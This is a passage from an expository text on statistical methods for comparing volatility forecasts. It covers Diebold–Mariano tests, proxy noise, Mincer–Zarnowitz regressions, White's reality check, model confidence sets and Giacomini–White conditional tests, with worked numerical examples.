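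*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* tests five forecasting methods with an option trading strategy. Each day, the strategy compares each stock's forecast volatility with the volatility implied by its option prices. It buys straddles on the fifth of stocks where the forecast is highest relative to implied volatility, and sells them on the fifth where it is lowest. HAR with common factors had the highest average return and Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation), although it had the worst RMSE, MAE and QLIKE of the five methods.

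The strategy uses only how the forecasts rank the stocks, and multiplying every forecast by three leaves that ranking unchanged. Forecasts that are far too high on average can therefore still lead to the right options, even though the error scores penalise them for being too high.

The profits should be treated with caution, because the returns leave out trading costs and the study included options with bid-ask spreads as wide as half the price. A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.80 is nearly 13 when annualized, far higher than investors could expect in practice. The test is therefore better evidence of which forecasts rank the stocks usefully than of how much money they would make. A trader who used the same forecasts to price the straddles, instead of ranking them, would pay far too much.

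## Testing whether one forecast is better than another

A proxy-robust loss ranks forecasts correctly on average, but over a finite test period the worse forecast can score better by luck. Before calling one forecast better, researchers therefore check whether the gap in average loss is larger than chance would usually produce. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995.

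### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test works on the daily difference between the losses of two forecasts, $h_A$ and $h_B$:

$$d_t = L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_{A,t}) - L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_{B,t})$$

A positive $d_t$ means that forecast B had the lower loss that day. The hypothesis under test is that the expected difference is zero. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

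$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega/n}}, \qquad \hat\Omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of $d_t$, $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sample covariance between $d_t$ and its value $j$ days earlier, $d_{t-j}$, and the weights $w_j$ shrink as $j$ grows. If the two forecasts are equally good and the test period is long, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

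The covariance terms matter because one model's advantage often lasts for days or weeks. After a crash, for example, the forecasts from a slow model may stay too low for a month. If the correlation between one day's $d_t$ and the next is 0.3 and fades geometrically, the correct standard error is 36% larger than the one that ignores the correlation, and a t-statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.8. The correlation is stronger at longer horizons. Two 22-day forecasts made on consecutive days cover 21 of the same days, so their errors will be similar.

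The number of lags $J$ is a judgement call. Patton and Sheppard use the cube root of the number of days, rounded up, which is 7 for a 250-day test.

### How proxy noise widens the standard error

Under a proxy-robust loss, $d_t$ is linear in the proxy, with slope $C(h_A) - C(h_B)$, so noise in an unbiased proxy increases the variance of $d_t$ without shifting its mean. Holzmann and Klar, in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, split that variance into two parts:

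$$\mathrm{Var}(d_t) = E\left\{\left[C(h_{A,t}) - C(h_{B,t})\right]^2 \mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})\right\} + \mathrm{Var}\left\{E(d_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})\right\}$$

The right-hand term measures how much the expected advantage of one forecast changes from day to day, and it is the same for every unbiased proxy. The other term shrinks as the proxy gets more precise.

If the true variance is 1 every day and returns are normal, forecasts of 1 and 0.9 have an expected difference in squared error of 0.01 with any of the proxies below. The choice of proxy changes only the standard error.

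| Proxy | Standard deviation of $d_t$ | Typical t-statistic after 250 days | Days needed for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 0.283 | 0.6 | 6,300 |
| Daily range | 0.128 | 1.2 | 1,300 |
| Realised variance, 13 returns | 0.078 | 2.0 | 480 |
| Realised variance, 78 returns | 0.032 | 4.9 | 80 |

These gains are too optimistic for real markets, where nobody can predict a day's integrated variance exactly. The unpredictable part adds noise around the conditional variance that no proxy can remove. If one-day errors in log variance have a variance of about 0.32, as the foundation-model study implies, the test would need about 9,800 days with squared returns or 1,300 with five-minute data. Five-minute data then reduce the number of days needed by a factor of about eight, instead of 78.

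Under mean absolute error (MAE), noise also shifts the mean of $d_t$, so the test can find the wrong forecast significantly better. In the earlier comparison of forecasts of 1 and 0.455 when the true variance is 1, the typical t-statistic after 250 days of squared returns is about 3.5 in favour of the low forecast, and about 94% of such tests would find it significantly better than the correct one. If the forecasts are instead scored against realised variance from 78 returns, the correct forecast has the lower expected MAE, by 0.42.

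In one simulated example, Holzmann and Klar show how much the choice of proxy and loss can matter. They generated 1,500 days of returns from a GARCH(1,1) model, then forecast the last 1,000 days with GARCH(1,1) and with ARCH models that use only the last one, two or seven squared returns. They re-estimated every model on a rolling window of 500 days. The table gives the Diebold–Mariano statistics for GARCH against each ARCH model, with positive values favouring GARCH.

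| Loss and proxy | ARCH, 1 lag | ARCH, 2 lags | ARCH, 7 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, squared returns | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MSE, realised variance | 3.98 | 3.92 | 3.51 |
| QLIKE, realised variance | 5.59 | 5.52 | 4.39 |

Four years of forecasts, scored with squared returns and MSE, were not enough to distinguish the true model from one that uses only the previous day's data. Holzmann and Klar found the same pattern when they repeated the exercise 500 times. With realised variance and QLIKE, the test could even distinguish GARCH forecasts, whose parameters were estimated, from the true variance. The gains were smaller when the intraday returns had very fat tails, because a few extreme intraday returns make realised variance noisy too.

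They also compared five models on hourly Bitcoin, Ether and XRP returns over 1,261 days to October 2021. Replacing squared returns with the sum of 24 squared hourly returns made the test much more sensitive under QLIKE, but made only a slight difference for Bitcoin under MSE. The best model under QLIKE with hourly data was a component GARCH, which splits the variance into a slow part and a fast part.

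### Tests of a single forecast

To test whether a single forecast is right, researchers use the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of the proxy on the forecast, but Patton and Sheppard found that its test of the intercept and slope works badly in short samples.

One study simulated a GARCH(1,1) market with 78 normally distributed returns a day and tested a perfect forecast at the 5% level, repeating this 10,000 times. A good test should reject the perfect forecast 5% of the time. The standard regression rejected it far more often, even with standard errors meant to allow for noise that varies from day to day.

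| Days in the test | Squared returns, standard | Squared returns, weighted | Half-hourly returns, standard | Half-hourly returns, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 250 | 16% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| 500 | 12% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The weighted version divides everything by the forecast:

$$\frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{h_t} = a\,\frac{1}{h_t} + b + e_t$$

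If the forecast is right, the noise in a squared return is proportional to the variance, so dividing by the forecast gives every day's error the same spread, and turbulent days no longer dominate the estimates. With squared returns, the weighted regression detected bad forecasts about as often as the standard regression did with twice as many days of data.

Patton and Sheppard measured power, the chance of detecting a wrong forecast, using simulated forecasts that returned to the long-run variance too quickly or too slowly. About 100 days of half-hourly returns gave similar power to 1,000 days of squared daily returns. This tenfold reduction in the days needed is probably an upper limit for real data, because each day's variance in their simulation was fixed the evening before.

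A third option is to regress the ratio $\hat\sigma_t^2/h_t$ on its value from the previous day, since the ratio should be unpredictable if the forecast is good. This test rejected perfect forecasts at close to the right rate even in short samples, but it was generally worse at detecting bad ones.

Researchers can also include two forecasts in the same regression. If forecast A already contains everything useful in forecast B, the coefficients should be one on A and zero on B. This is called an encompassing test. It can show that the forecast that scores worse still contains useful information the other lacks, so combining the two may be more accurate than using either alone.

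### Which loss detects differences most often

Patton and Sheppard ran a similar experiment for Diebold–Mariano tests, using six members of Patton's family of proxy-robust losses, with $b$ ranging from $-5$ to $2$. One forecast was the true variance multiplied by a random error with a standard deviation of about 6%, to imitate estimation error. The other came from a GARCH model that was too persistent or not persistent enough, with a random error of the same size.

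When the two forecasts were equally good, the test falsely rejected about 4% to 7% of the time with most of the loss functions. With $b = 2$, the rate was only 2% to 3%, probably because averages of squared returns raised to such high powers don't converge to a normal distribution.

When the forecasts differed, QLIKE usually had the most power, and power fell sharply for large values of $b$. The exception was the shortest test with squared returns. With squared returns as the proxy, power was low for every loss and averaged below 30% even with 1,000 days. Patton and Sheppard note that their normally distributed returns are close to an ideal case, and that the fatter tails of real returns should hurt MSE more.

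QLIKE's advantage comes largely from how each loss weights the days. In the earlier example, a year has 240 calm days with a variance of 0.64 and ten turbulent days with a variance of 6.25. Suppose we compare a perfect forecast with one that is always 10% too low. Under QLIKE with squared returns, each day provides the same amount of evidence. Under MSE, the ten turbulent days contribute nearly all the noise, and the whole year provides about as much evidence as 16 days of constant variance would.

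This argument assumes that the forecast error is proportional to the variance. If one model is better only in crises, MSE may detect the difference sooner because it gives those days more weight. Holzmann and Klar know of no theorem that makes QLIKE more powerful in general, and in their XRP data MSE separated the models better.

### Comparing many models at once

A t-statistic of 2 is much weaker evidence if it belongs to the best of hundreds of models. Suppose a researcher tests 330 models against a benchmark, each at the 5% level, and none is better or worse than the benchmark. About 16 will look significantly better by chance. If the 330 tests were independent, the best model would need a t-statistic of about 3.6, instead of 1.64, to keep the chance of any false discovery at 5%.

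Volatility models are far from independent, since many are small variations on GARCH, so a threshold of 3.6 would be too strict. In 2000 Halbert White proposed the reality check, which finds the right threshold from the data. It tests whether any model beats a chosen benchmark:

1. Compute each model's average gain over the benchmark, and take the largest.
2. Draw a new sample by picking blocks of consecutive days at random from the test period, using the same days for every model. This preserves the correlation between models and between neighbouring days.
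3. Subtract each model's original average gain, so that no model has a true advantage in the new sample, and record the largest gain that remains.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often chance alone produces a gain as large as the real one.

Very bad models weaken this test because their erratic forecasts can produce large gains by luck. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability divides each gain by its standard error and stops clearly inferior models from raising the significance threshold.

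Hansen and Lunde used both tests to compare 330 models, which combined 55 variance equations with three treatments of the average return and two distributions for the draws. They included an equation that no published work had yet applied, because the test has to count every model that researchers might have tried, including the unsuccessful ones. They estimated the models on 1,254 daily returns of the Deutschmark against the dollar and 2,378 of IBM shares, and used intraday returns to measure volatility in the evaluation period.

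They reported seven criteria: squared error on variances, on volatilities and on logs, proportional squared error, QLIKE, and absolute error on variances and on volatilities. The tests clearly found better models when the benchmark was an ARCH model with one lag, so they had some power. When the benchmark was GARCH(1,1), the 2001 working paper found no significant improvement for either asset.

In their 2005 article, which used a new set of realised variances for IBM, they found that GARCH(1,1) was now clearly inferior to models with a leverage effect, in which a fall in the share price raises volatility more than an equal rise does. For the exchange rate, they still found no evidence that anything beat GARCH(1,1). The reality check had too little power to tell good models from bad ones in their data, which is a reason to be wary of the earlier "no significant difference". A leverage effect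 is also more plausible for a share than for an exchange rate, where a fall in one currency is a rise in the other.

Unlike both of these tests, the model confidence set, from Hansen, Lunde and James Nason, does not need a benchmark. *The "Rough" HAR Model* (2026), which applies it to forecasts of realised variance, describes the steps. The procedure first tests whether all the models are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest, repeating until the test no longer rejects. In a long sample, a 90% set includes the best model with a probability of at least 90%.

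Each model also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value of any test up to and including the one that removed it. Suppose there are four models, and the successive tests have p-values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30. The first two models removed both get a p-value of 0.02. The 90% set contains the other two, because the third test's p-value is above 0.10 and the procedure stops there.

A large set means that the data could not separate the models, not that the models are equally good. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* computed a set for each of its 50 assets under QLIKE. According to the paper, the sets were large because loss differences on a single asset are noisy and the procedure accounts for all 136 pairwise comparisons among the 17 models at once.

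The study also runs 800 Diebold–Mariano tests for each model, against 16 opponents on 50 assets, and counts how many the model wins significantly. The counts are not corrected for the number of tests. If all the models were equally good, each would still win about 20 of its 800 tests by chance if the tests are two-sided, or about 40 if they are one-sided. The assets' volatilities also tend to move together, so 50 assets provide much less than 50 times the evidence of one.

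*Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* builds its sets from seven main models and leaves out the variants of its own model that it also tested. This keeps the comparison with outside benchmarks simple, but the sets understate the role of luck if researchers choose a main model after seeing how its variants did in the test period. The study's primary loss is MSE on volatilities, so its tests can favour forecasts that are too low, and correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix this.

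### Comparisons that depend on market conditions

Two forecasts can have the same average loss even though each is predictably better at certain times. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test whether anyone could have known beforehand which forecast would do better. Their hypothesis is that

$$E(d_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = 0$$

on every day, whereas Diebold and Mariano's is that $d_t$ averages zero overall. The researcher chooses some variables $w_{t-1}$ that might predict the difference, such as last week's volatility or yesterday's $d_t$. If the hypothesis is true, the products $Z_t = w_{t-1}d_t$ average zero. The test statistic is

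$$n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega_Z^{-1}\,\bar Z, \qquad \hat\Omega_Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Z_t Z_t'$$

and the researcher compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are variables.

Suppose model A's QLIKE is lower than model B's by 0.05 after calm weeks and higher by 0.05 after turbulent ones, with 250 days of each. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test does not reject equal accuracy. If $d_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 around its average in each group, the conditional statistic is about 13.5, above the 5% threshold of 5.99. Giacomini and White suggest regressing past differences on the conditioning variables to predict the next difference, then using the method with the lower predicted loss.

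The test cannot detect a pattern that the chosen variables miss, and irrelevant variables reduce its power. Patton and Sheppard suggested using it to compare volatility forecasts in calm and turbulent markets or in bull and bear markets, but as of 2007 they had seen no one do so.

Giacomini and White also change the test to compare whole forecasting methods, including the estimation window, whereas many tests compare models as if researchers knew their true parameters. A simple model with well-estimated parameters can therefore beat a correct model with many poorly estimated ones. They require a window of limited length, which rules out estimating on all the data to date.

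This approach avoids a problem with nested models. GARCH(1,1) becomes an ARCH model when $\beta = 0$, so if the true $\beta$ is 0, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows. The average loss difference and its standard error then both shrink to zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this problem differently, by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The disturbance keeps the statistic well behaved when the models overlap and has a negligible effect in long samples when they don't.

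*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises a more basic objection, that Giacomini and White's hypothesis cannot be true when researchers estimate parameters on a rolling window. A result in Giacomini and White's own working paper illustrates the problem. Two different forecasts have the same expected squared error on a given day only if the true value lies exactly halfway between them. To simulate data that satisfied the hypothesis, Giacomini and White had to centre each outcome on the midpoint of the two forecasts. There is no reason to expect real variances to fall at that midpoint day after day.

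Rejecting a hypothesis that could not have been true provides little information by itself. Regressing loss differences on market conditions can still show when each forecast does better, and the size of the predicted differences is probably more informative than the p-value.

### Measurement error in conditional tests

Conditional tests of volatility forecasts also have to use a proxy. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2023), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, show that this is harmless when the loss is exactly robust, meaning that the proxy leaves the expected loss difference unchanged in size as well as in sign. The losses with this property are the ones Savage described. Since $w_{t-1}$ is fixed before the day begins, the proxy also leaves the expected value of the loss difference times $w_{t-1}$ unchanged, and researchers can run the test as usual. More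 precise proxies make the test more powerful, as they do for the Diebold–Mariano test.

Hoga and Dimitriadis also show that exactly robust losses exist only for forecasts of a mean. This includes forecasts of the conditional variance but not of a bank's daily loss limit, which is a quantile of the return. A researcher who scores loss limits directly therefore cannot be sure that replacing the daily return with a less noisy measure will preserve the ranking, even if the limits come from volatility forecasts.

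Tests that compare forecasts of loss limits have to rely on the few days when losses come near the limit. In the simulations of *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025), a Diebold–Mariano test on limits that losses should exceed on 1% or 2.5% of days detected a wrong volatility model less than 10% of the time with 251 or 500 days of forecasts. Its power was much higher for less extreme limits and longer test periods.

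With even rarer events, the test can favor the worse forecast rather than just fail to find a difference. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies interval forecasts that should contain nearly all outcomes. When the outcome falls inside both intervals, the score depends only on their widths. If neither interval misses during the test period, the narrower one scores better every day, and the test finds it significantly better even if it is too narrow. An interval that misses one day in 1,000 has a 78% chance of no misses in a 250-day test. Tests of variance forecasts are less prone to this problem because each day's price moves carry some information about the variance.
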